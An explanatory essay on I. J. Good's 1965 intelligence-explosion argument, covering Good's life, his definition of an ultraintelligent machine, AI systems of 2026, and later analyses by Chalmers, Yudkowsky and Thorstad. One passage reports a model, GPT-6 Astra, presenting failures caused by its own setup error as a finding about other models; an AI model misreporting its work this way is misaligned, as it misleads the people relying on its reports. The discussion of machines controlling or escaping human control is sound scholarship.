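# I. J. Good's 1965 argument about the first ultraintelligent machine, and how it was first received

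## I. J. Good and the 1965 paper

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is a 1965 paper by the British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009), known to friends as Jack. It is about what would happen if people built a machine cleverer than any of them. Much of the later writing about artificial intelligence (AI) that improves itself in a runaway process starts from this paper, and Good's name for that process, the "intelligence explosion", is still used.

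In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people and could design even better machines. The argument depends mainly on this inference. The better machines could presumably do the same, and Good thought the result would certainly be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. People would then have no need to invent anything else, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, and Good thought it more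 likely than not that somebody would build one before the year 2000.

### Codebreaker and statistician

Good was born Isidore Jacob Gudak. His father, a watchmaker from Russian-ruled Poland, ran an antique jewellery shop in London. Good studied mathematics at Jesus College, Cambridge, won the county chess championship in 1939 and finished his doctorate in 1941. His chess mattered when he was interviewed for war work. According to MacTutor's *Irving John Good*, a biography from the mathematics-history archive at St Andrews, one of his interviewers was Hugh Alexander, twice British chess champion. Good recalled that people at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, believed chess players and mathematicians had an aptitude for breaking ciphers.

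He reported there on 27 May 1941 and joined Hut 8, the section under Alan Turing that worked on breaking the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher. According to the Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, Turing found Good napping on the floor during his first night shift and stopped speaking to him until Good used statistics to speed up an essential trial-and-error step in the codebreaking. The two became close enough to play chess and Go together, and Good remembered talking with Turing about machine intelligence and automatic chess.

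In 1943 Good moved to the mathematician Max Newman's section, which used electronic machines against a different family of German ciphers. His work there on Colossus, a large electronic digital computer that was not quite general-purpose, made him one of the first people with practical experience of using an electronic computer. The IEEE Computer Society's profile, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, credits him with more than half the theory for the machine's use.

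After the war Newman took him to Manchester University, where Good lectured in mathematics and joined the project that built the Manchester Mark I computer. (The IEEE Computer Society dates the move to 1945 and the Guardian to 1947. The earlier date fits better with the Guardian's statement that he spent three years there, since he left in 1948.) He then spent eleven years at Government Communications Headquarters, the successor to Bletchley Park, three at the Admiralty Research Laboratory, and two at the Institute for Defense Analyses in the United States. From 1964 to 1967 he held a research fellowship at Trinity College, Oxford, together with a post at the Atlas Computer Laboratory. In July 1967 he became a professor of statistics at what is now Virginia Tech, and he stayed there. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) describes him as one of the founders of modern Bayesian inference, which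 treats a probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence comes in. Stanley Kubrick also consulted him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Good's approach to statistics shows in his speculative work. In his first book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), he argued that every application of probability depends at some point on a subjective estimate. He was therefore comfortable putting odds on unprecedented events, as he often did when he wrote about thinking machines.

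### Computers of the day, and the perceptron

The computers of Good's time were far from the machine he imagined. In a lecture at the end of 1958, which IBM printed as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he conceded that nobody had yet programmed a computer to do much that was very close to thinking. Existing programs could play checkers and chess and prove theorems in logic and geometry. Good's confidence rested more on the speed and reliability of electronics in handling information than on these programs.

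The situation had improved only a little by the time of the 1965 paper. Good wrote that a chess player could already use a computer "quite effectively" as a sort of rough paper, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy and the player imagination. A machine could also store ten million statements, as many as he supposed anyone could learn in a lifetime. Finding the right one at the right moment was harder, and he called human recall near magic. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but he contrasted this with the human cerebral cortex, whose roughly five billion nerve cells worked in parallel to a degree that no existing computer approached.

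Researchers were trying two routes to intelligent machines. Most took some activity that seems to need intelligence, such as chess, analysed it and wrote a program to reproduce it. A minority hoped to copy something of the brain's structure, perhaps without fully understanding it. The best-known product of the second approach was the perceptron, an early artificial neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The US Navy supported the work from July 1957. Rosenblatt assumed that an organism has to learn how the world of light and sound is organised. The standard illustration was the question of whether a newborn shown many squares and circles would come to tell them apart.

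The perceptron Good described has a mosaic of sensory points, each either on or off. Random connections, some exciting and some inhibiting, lead from these points to a set of association units. If an association unit has exciting connections from *x* active points and inhibiting connections from *y* active points, its input is *x* − *y* and its output is (*x* − *y*)*v*, where *v* is the unit's current "value". The association units drive response units. The simplest design has two possible responses, each with its own association units, and the experimenter trains the machine by choosing which response sends reinforcement back. Reinforcement increases *v*, which makes similar pictures more likely to produce the same response later, so the machine can learn to recognize a square without anyone writing down a definition of one.

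IBM had hired Good for a few weeks partly to evaluate the perceptron, and he was not greatly impressed. Rosenblatt had replaced his first theorems with new ones and then said that the new ones were wrong too. The experiments were hard to understand from the publications. A perceptron could apparently distinguish shapes in the left half of its field from shapes in the right half, but as far as Good could learn, its ability to tell squares from circles was only a rumour. He listed the choice of a good name as Rosenblatt's first achievement, since it had brought publicity and a grant of $100,000. Even so, he wanted the work to continue alongside the chess and theorem programs. He guessed that an efficient thinking machine would eventually combine a general-purpose computer with partly random networks, and he kept that guess in the 1965 paper.

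### The argument before 1965

About seven years before Good gave his lecture on perceptrons, Turing said in public that machines would overtake people. His *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951) was for a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester, with Newman as a regular panellist. Turing told his listeners that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. The passage does not mention machines designing other machines.

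The mathematician John von Neumann came nearer to that idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, quotes lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He said that below a critical size, an automaton that builds other automata can only build simpler ones. Above that size the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and more capable than itself. His claim was about complexity in general, and in the lectures he drew no conclusions from it about inventors losing their occupation.

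It is hard to settle how much Good owed to Turing or von Neumann. Neither the 1959 lecture nor the 1965 paper lists anything by Turing in its references, and the conversations at Bletchley that Good recalled were about machine intelligence and chess. The lecture does use the phrase "critical size", and its references include von Neumann, though for work on a different problem, how to get reliable behaviour from unreliable parts. On the intelligence explosion itself, the 1965 paper cites only Good's own earlier writings: a 1951 book review, the 1959 lecture on perceptrons, and a 1962 essay called "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence".

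Good gave the lecture on 17 December 1958 at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Nearly all of it is about nerve cells, learning and perceptrons. Towards the end he discussed how much money should be spent on artificial brains, which required guessing the chance of success. He guessed that a really useful one would take twenty years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about thirteen to thirty years (roughly 1972 to 1988). This assumed that people would manage it within a century, which he thought more likely than not.

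Good described the explosion on the last page. Once people have a machine that is good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can set it to work designing a better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People will hand over every problem of science and technology to machines and will no longer need to work. Good said that the result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on what the machines did about the problem. The important thing, he thought, is therefore to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he did not say how to do so.

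Good also suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near the critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought that work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

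The lecture already contains most of the 1965 argument in rougher form, but it doesn't say how good "good enough" has to be. The 1965 definition settles this, since a machine that surpasses everyone at everything must surpass machine designers at design. The lecture's closing page also lacks the last-invention claim and the survival claim, but it is blunter about the danger. When Good weighed the value of an ultraintelligent machine in 1965, the bad outcome was that the human race might become "redundant", and he hoped for docility instead of the aim of serving people.

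The paper grew out of two talks Good gave, one at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962 and the other at the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in January 1963. The second was published as "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence", a title that also describes much of the final paper. Good completed a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. He therefore wrote it while at the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose typist he thanks, although the printed byline gives his Oxford and Atlas posts. The paper appeared in volume 6 of the annual *Advances in Computers*, between a chapter on information retrieval and one on digital training devices, according to the bibliography dblp. dblp dates the volume to 1965, but some later writers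 date it to 1966.

### What the fifty-eight pages contain

Readers who know the paper from quotations may be surprised by the rest of it. The list below gives its contents, with lengths calculated from the starting pages.

| Section of the paper | First page | Approximate length in pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 31 | 2 |
| Ultraintelligent machines and their value | 33 | 4 |
| Communication as regeneration | 37 | 3 |
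| Some representations of "meaning" | 40 | 3 |
| Recall and information retrieval | 43 | 11 |
| Cell assemblies and subassemblies | 54 | 20 |
| An assembly theory of meaning | 74 | 3 |
| The economy of meaning | 77 | 1 |
| Conclusions | 78 | 2 |
| Appendix on informational and causal interactions | 80 | 3 |
| References | 83 | 6 |

In one paragraph at the start of the second section, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine, argues that it could design better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion, and calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it. The paragraph has five sentences and about 110 words. In the last two sentences, Good only remarks that this point is seldom made outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. The longest section, five times the length of the one on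 ultraintelligent machines, covers his "subassembly" theory of how groups of nerve cells carry memories and meanings.

Good held that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the brain, or thought, or both, and he meant the long middle of the paper to contribute to that understanding. He offered no blueprint. He defended speculating on the ground that any endeavour needs the most speculation at its start, and he described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions. The paper contains plenty of mathematics, on such matters as the probability that a document is the one a library user wants, or how far a statement changes what a listener thinks next, but it has no equation for the intelligence explosion. Good supported his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow only with the verbal argument in that one paragraph.

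The docility proviso is easy to lose in such a compressed passage. MacTutor quotes the paragraph but puts a full stop after "need ever make", where Good had a comma and then the proviso. Good himself omits it from his conclusions, forty-five pages later, when he repeats that the machine will be the last invention people need make.

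## What counts as an ultraintelligent machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This sets a very high standard for the machine's ability, but does not specify what goals the machine has or whether it feels anything. Good did mention whether a machine could feel pain, but as one of several ethical problems that such machines would raise.

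### "Far surpass", "all" and "any man"

Good never put a number on "far". Taken literally, the requirement that a machine far surpass people cannot be met in some activities. Two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can far surpass a person who already plays perfectly. The requirement makes sense only where people fall well short of the best possible performance, as they surely do in mathematics and engineering. In those fields, "far" gives the argument a margin of safety, because a machine only slightly better than the best engineer might do worse than that engineer on another day.

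Good also wrote that a chess program would sometimes beat a grandmaster just by playing a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, with the bishops kept on opposite colours and Black's pieces mirroring White's. This gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions, too many for memorised openings to help much, and leaves the general principles of the game unchanged. By this standard, a machine surpasses a person at chess if it is better at working out what to do in a position that nobody has prepared for.

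Good did not list the "intellectual activities", but he clearly had a wide range in mind. He expected the machine to use ordinary language very fluently, to teach its own instructor, to translate, and perhaps to produce "fine prose and poetry at high speed". The definition excludes manual work and, on any sensible reading, a few odd cases such as recalling one's own childhood, where each person has an unfair advantage.

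The phrase "any man however clever" means that the machine must far outperform the best living person at every intellectual activity. That person changes with the activity, from the world champion in chess to other people in algebra and verse. The machine must therefore far exceed a combined standard that no single person has come near.

Good did not always use the word this strictly. In an aside, he cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons (nerve cells) as a human, and added that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. His definition would require such a whale to be better at engineering than any human. He was presumably joking, or using the word loosely for a brain bigger than ours.

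### Neighbouring ideas

Good thought that nobody would have much reason to build a human-level machine, one that does roughly what an ordinary person can do. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed about the economics, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. If he was right, engineers would soon move past human level, and Bowden's objection overlooks the ultraintelligent machine that would make the project worthwhile.

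Being superior to people in a single field does not make a machine ultraintelligent. Computers in the 1960s were already faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but Good did not regard them as anywhere near ultraintelligent.

The usual term today is "superintelligence". In his 2014 book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This is close to Good's idea but looser in two ways. "Any intellect" includes enhanced brains and perhaps well-organised groups of people, while Good was defining a kind of machine. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, which is more realistic and accommodates cases such as noughts and crosses and childhood memories. But if machine design were one of the exceptions, a superintelligence would be no better than people at designing its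 successor, a possibility that Good's "all" rules out.

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means something less demanding than Good's ultraintelligent machine. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Mollick (2026) took it to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that one can do with a computer. Each part of this definition is weaker than the corresponding part of Good's.

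| Idea | How good the machine must be | At which activities | Compared with whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Far better | All intellectual activities | The best person at each one |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Greatly better | Virtually all domains of interest | Human beings |
| AGI (Mollick) | As good | Most intellectual tasks on a computer | Most human experts |
| Human-level machine | About as good | The ordinary range | An ordinary person |
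| Machine superior in one field | Better | One | The best person in that field |

### An average mind at a million times the speed

A machine that thought exactly like an average person, but a million times faster, would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. It would beat everybody at any activity where an average person lacks only time.

Chess might be such an activity. If a tournament player takes three minutes over a move, the machine has the equivalent of nearly six years to think, and in the hour before the game it could have done the equivalent of more than a century of study. Good thought that much of the imagination in chess can become routine, and that ideas that take imagination for an amateur are often routine for a master. An average mind could learn many of these routines in a century, if it could remember them.

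Speed seems less helpful in poetry. A fast machine of average talent might produce some good lines in a million years of writing verse, but it would have to pick them out with only average taste. Hard mathematics falls somewhere in between. The machine can check a proof as soon as it has one, so it can make a great many bad guesses, but it may never find the idea the proof needs. It would therefore surpass everyone in speed, but in quality only where time can substitute for talent. This falls short of Good's definition, though the machine would certainly change the world.

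The example also assumes faster thinking, which fast electronics alone do not guarantee. Good expected computers to have pulse rates about a million times the brain's, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to match the brain's parallel working.

### A thousand engineers

A company with a thousand engineers would not meet Good's definition, even if we overlook that it is not a machine, because it does not far surpass every individual at all intellectual activities. It does so at designing an airliner, which no single engineer could do in a lifetime. But a thousand engineers voting on chess moves might well lose to the world champion, and they would probably write a worse poem than one good poet. If the company hired the champion and the poet, it would only match them at chess and poetry, whereas Good's machine would have to far surpass them.

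Good compares the machine with individuals ("any man") rather than with organisations. Organisations do best at work that people can divide into parts, such as designing complicated machines. A machine could therefore be better than any individual engineer and still be unable to design better machines than the team that built it.

### The AI systems of late 2026

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are extraordinary at some things and mediocre at others. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced two versions of one model with different safeguards. Before release, the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's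 Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step.

The Remote Labor Index tests more mundane work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the AI passes if its work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) reports the pass rates that Anthropic published: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Opus 5.5, an older Anthropic model, and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. So a model with a nearly perfect score on very hard mathematics failed about four in five of these projects.

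These scores are rising fast. Hinchcliffe notes that the best was only a few percent about a year earlier. He adds that the index covers a restricted sample of tasks, under particular conditions and with particular tools, so some failures may be due more to the set-up than to the model's intellect. But even a score of 100% would not make a machine ultraintelligent, because the index only requires an AI to match one hired professional, while Good required it to far surpass the best in the world.

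The research group Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tried AI on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded several models on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, by the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had handed it in. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, like coding, than at tasks that needed judgment. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard.

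Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is nearly general but much worse than people at some things. In one test, he had it rebuild a notoriously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He thought the work would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect this.

None of these systems is an ultraintelligent machine, but they surpass nearly everyone at some of the activities usually considered the most intellectual. Good's definition doesn't include a term for such machines. In 1959 he suspected that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near the critical size. Either he was wrong, or the present systems are nearer to that size than their freelance work suggests.

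### Does the argument need "all"?

The word "all" in Good's definition matters to the inference to better machines only because it guarantees that the machine is better than people at designing them. The argument would work equally well for a machine that had only this ability and could not animate a cartoon or write a sonnet. It can therefore start from a much weaker condition than Good's definition.

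The weaker condition should be read as skill at designing AI, because the machines designed must themselves be good designers. Anthropic says that its newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. This is machine design, but a device that cannot design anything does not continue the chain.

Designing AI involves mathematics and programming, as well as deciding which experiments are worth running and noticing when a result is an artefact. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about those models. A machine that makes mistakes like this is not yet better than people at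 designing AI, however good its code is.

Still, much of the Remote Labor Index is irrelevant to the weaker condition. A machine could become the best AI researcher in the world and still fail at architecture and video animation for years. The 41.3% score is therefore strong evidence that Fable 5.2 is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but only weak evidence about how close it is to designing a better version of itself.

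*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared how much two models helped people with a task from AI research. Researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model to some purpose.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The task is a small part of designing an AI, and the study measured people working with a model, so it does not show whether the model would outdo people on its own. Good expected a period like this, in which people and machines in very close partnership would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats until somebody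 built an ultraintelligent machine.

Under the weaker condition, the machine only has to surpass people at designing AI. Such a machine could arrive sooner and be much less capable at other work, but the rest of Good's paragraph then follows less easily. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at inventing medicines and engines from the start, whereas a machine superior only at designing AI would leave those inventions to people until it or one of its successors designed something that could take them over. That is plausible, but it is an extra premise. The docility proviso also offers less assurance, because a brilliant designer with a poor grasp of human beings might be willing to tell us how to control it and still give bad advice.

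## From one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion

Good went from one ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Written out as numbered premises, the inference runs:

1. Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine is therefore far better than any person at designing machines.
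4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine can do the same, as can each of its successors, and the result is an intelligence explosion.

Bowden's objection that human brains are cheaper to make is a reason to doubt that anybody would build the machine. If somebody does, it is fairly safe to say that it will design better than any person, because Good's definition covers all intellectual work and designing is surely intellectual work, even if manufacturing the result also takes factories and electricity. It is harder to show that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design a machine better than itself, and harder still to show that this step would repeat. Good argued for neither claim. He wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he had been just as sure in his 1959 lecture.

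### Improving on people's best design

Being better than other people at everything does not generally enable a person to produce someone better than themselves. The best mathematician alive may be far better at mathematics than her parents and still not know how to have a child who is better at it than she is.

The design step is more plausible than this because people designed the machine, presumably as well as they could. The machine is better at designing than they are, so its best design should be better than theirs, which was the machine itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) spells out this reasoning in *The Singularity*. He also states a condition that Good left unstated, that people designed the machine.

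Those people would be a team, though, and a machine that far surpasses every individual engineer may still be a worse designer than the whole team. In that case, the best machine it can design may be worse than itself.

The builders could get around this by running a thousand copies of the machine, if they can afford the hardware, or by adding the machine to the team. The team should do better with the machine than without it, so the next machine should be better than the first. That would keep the process going, but people would still have some inventing to do, so this argument supports the intelligence explosion better than it supports the last-invention claim.

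The design step also assumes that people built the machine by a method that a better designer can improve to make a more intelligent machine. Chalmers calls such a method "extendible". Biological reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, is not obviously extendible. Neither is simulating a human brain neuron by neuron, because beyond a certain point a more accurate simulation is no more intelligent. Chalmers thinks that machine learning, artificial evolution and ordinary programming probably are extendible. For example, somebody who has produced an AI by machine learning can soon afterwards improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Good expected his machine to contain partly random networks, which nobody would have designed connection by connection, but a better designer could presumably still choose a larger network or a better way to train it.

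Finally, the machine needs resources comparable to those its builders had, since a brilliant designer with a tenth of the budget may do worse than a good one. Luck may also have helped produce the first ultraintelligent machine, if it was the one success among a hundred projects. But Good's machine *far* surpasses people, and a wide enough margin would make up for considerable bad luck and a smaller budget. The first machine could therefore plausibly design a better one, though "unquestionably" is too strong.

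### Why the repetition needs another premise

Good defined the first ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people, but his definition does not guarantee how far the second machine will surpass the first. The improvement may be very small, or it may be in the wrong abilities. If the second machine is better at physics and translation but no better at designing machines, the process stops there.

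So the later steps need the extra premise that each gain makes the new machine a good enough designer to achieve another. Even that premise does not guarantee an explosion, because the gains may shrink. An invented example shows how much depends on their size.

Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability and designs a machine that scores 110, a gain of 10. The table shows what happens if each later gain is half the previous one, equal to it, or 1.2 times as large.

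| Generations after the first machine | Each gain half the last | All gains equal | Each gain 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 122 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 174 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 360 |
| 20 | just under 120 | 300 | 1,967 |

Every machine in this table designs a machine better than itself, as Good said an ultraintelligent machine could. If each gain is half the previous one, the level never passes 120, however many generations follow. Equal gains produce steady growth. Only gains that increase by a fifth each time produce anything like an explosion, with the level at about 360 after ten generations and still accelerating.

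In general, if each gain is *r* times the last, the level after *n* generations is 100 + 10(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), for any *r* except 1. When *r* is less than 1, the level never passes 100 + 10/(1 − *r*). This ceiling is 120 when *r* is 0.5, 200 when it is 0.9, and 1,100 when it is 0.99. Good's argument can therefore still hold when gains shrink. If they shrink by only 1% each time, later machines eventually become more than ten times as good at design as the first one, though reaching ten times takes about 230 generations.

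How long each generation takes is separate from how much it gains. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them are finished within four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 4. If the gains also halve, the level after those four years is still only 120, even though infinitely many generations have passed.

This timetable soon becomes hard to believe. The tenth generation would take about 34 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. If each generation also needs a month that nobody can shorten, perhaps to manufacture chips, then a hundred generations take a little over twelve years, and the total time keeps growing without limit as more generations follow.

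### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

Chalmers divided the argument into premises that a critic can deny separately. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Good's ultraintelligent machine is at least an AI+, so Good's reasoning supports the third premise.

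Each premise also has the qualification "absent defeaters". Good went from what a machine *could* design to what *would* happen, but a machine able to design its successor may never do so. A war might prevent it, or governments might forbid it. The machine might also be disinclined to do it, either because people designed it that way or because it realised a successor would not be in its interests. Chalmers thinks such motives, in people or machines, are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion.

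David Chalmers's most crucial assumption is what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people have an intelligence of 100 and the best machine they can design has 110. That machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are, so it can design one at least 1.1 times as intelligent as their best, which is 1.1 × 110, or 121. The machine at 121 can then design one at 133.1, and so on. Each gain is 1.1 times the last, so the growth accelerates.

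Chalmers points out that the thesis only needs to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, and only for some type of machine that people can build. At 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations.

Chalmers also shows how to make the argument without the word "intelligence". It works for any capacity, such as programming, where an increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. This version still needs a further argument that other abilities will improve too, as does the version based on the weaker condition of skill at designing AI. Chalmers suspects that enough of them will, but treats the question as open.

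Whether the gains accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a machine's score doubles with every generation, from 100 to 200 to 400, the gains accelerate, but on a logarithmic scale the same machines improve by equal steps. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which the argument succeeds, there will be another on which it fails, so he restricts it to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive idea of intelligence. That restriction is reasonable, but intuition doesn't help much in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10% or 5% more intelligent than another.

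Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle to the existence of any self-amplifying ability. In his example, a 10% increase leads to a 5% increase, then 2.5%, and so on, so an ability that starts at 100 levels off at about 121. He replies that a 10% increase in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase well over 10%. As evidence, he takes the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human to be relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing of importance. He adds that even if returns do diminish, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

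### Yudkowsky and the nuclear pile

Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "Many have since gone on to question Good's unquestionable." He thought the unsolved problem was how much more thinking ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself, which he called the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Yudkowsky, Chalmers and MacTutor all leave out the docility proviso when they quote Good's paragraph.

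He introduced it with the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. The behavior of a uranium pile depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In the invented example, *k* corresponds to *r*, the ratio of each gain to the one before it.

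Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as the fragments of split atoms decayed. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been only 0.9946. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

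A similar delay could greatly slow an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, the AI rewrites its own software or gets access to far more computers, and can immediately use each improvement to look for the next. If it had to wait for somebody to build a new chip factory after each improvement, the same returns would produce much slower growth.

Yudkowsky described three positions that people might take on the value of *k*:

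- **Below 1, a "fizzle".** Many problems in computing need exponentially more work for each equal improvement in the result. If an AI does an amount of work *w* on itself, it gains only log(*w*), and adding that gain to its next effort hardly helps. With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915.
- **Slightly above 1, a "combustion".** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries. Any single AI would contribute only a little to progress in computing, so growth would speed up gradually. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
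- **Well above 1, an "explosion".** Human beings have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, and an AI could do the equivalent. Evolution also did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

The evidence from evolution is weaker than it looks, and Yudkowsky himself called his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". At best, it suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder for natural selection to find. It doesn't show how much more a slightly better designer can achieve, because *Homo erectus* did not design *Homo sapiens*. The economic evidence does involve designers, but it comes entirely from a period when the researchers' brains stayed the same.

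Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of uranium bricks would make his pile critical. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood thinking well enough to make a similar calculation for an AI. He hoped for answers to cruder questions, such as whether *k* would be above 1.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He thinks the weak point is the growth that is supposed to follow. Most believers in an intelligence explosion expect machines to quickly become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

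He regards this as an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and he warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep so far. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous 1960 model it became infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad expects growth to slow mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold.

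The semiconductor case can support either side. The doubling continued because companies put far more people and money into the research. Thorstad says they cannot keep doing that, and he is probably right about human researchers. But in Good's argument each improvement also produces better researchers, so research effort and difficulty rise together, and the outcome depends on which rises faster. Thorstad answers that ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. That would make growth slow eventually, but not necessarily soon. Chalmers needs his thesis to hold for only a limited number of generations, and we cannot infer from the drug figures how many AI research would allow.

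Thorstad also points out that one bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If a tenth of an algorithm's running time cannot be reduced, the algorithm can never become more than ten times faster. This is true of a fixed algorithm, but a better designer might find another one that avoids the slow part. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an intelligent system would look for a way round whatever was slowing it, unlike the uranium bricks in his nuclear pile, which do not try to push out the rod damping the reaction. Factories and power stations are harder to get round than slow code, as the month needed to make chips showed in the invented example.

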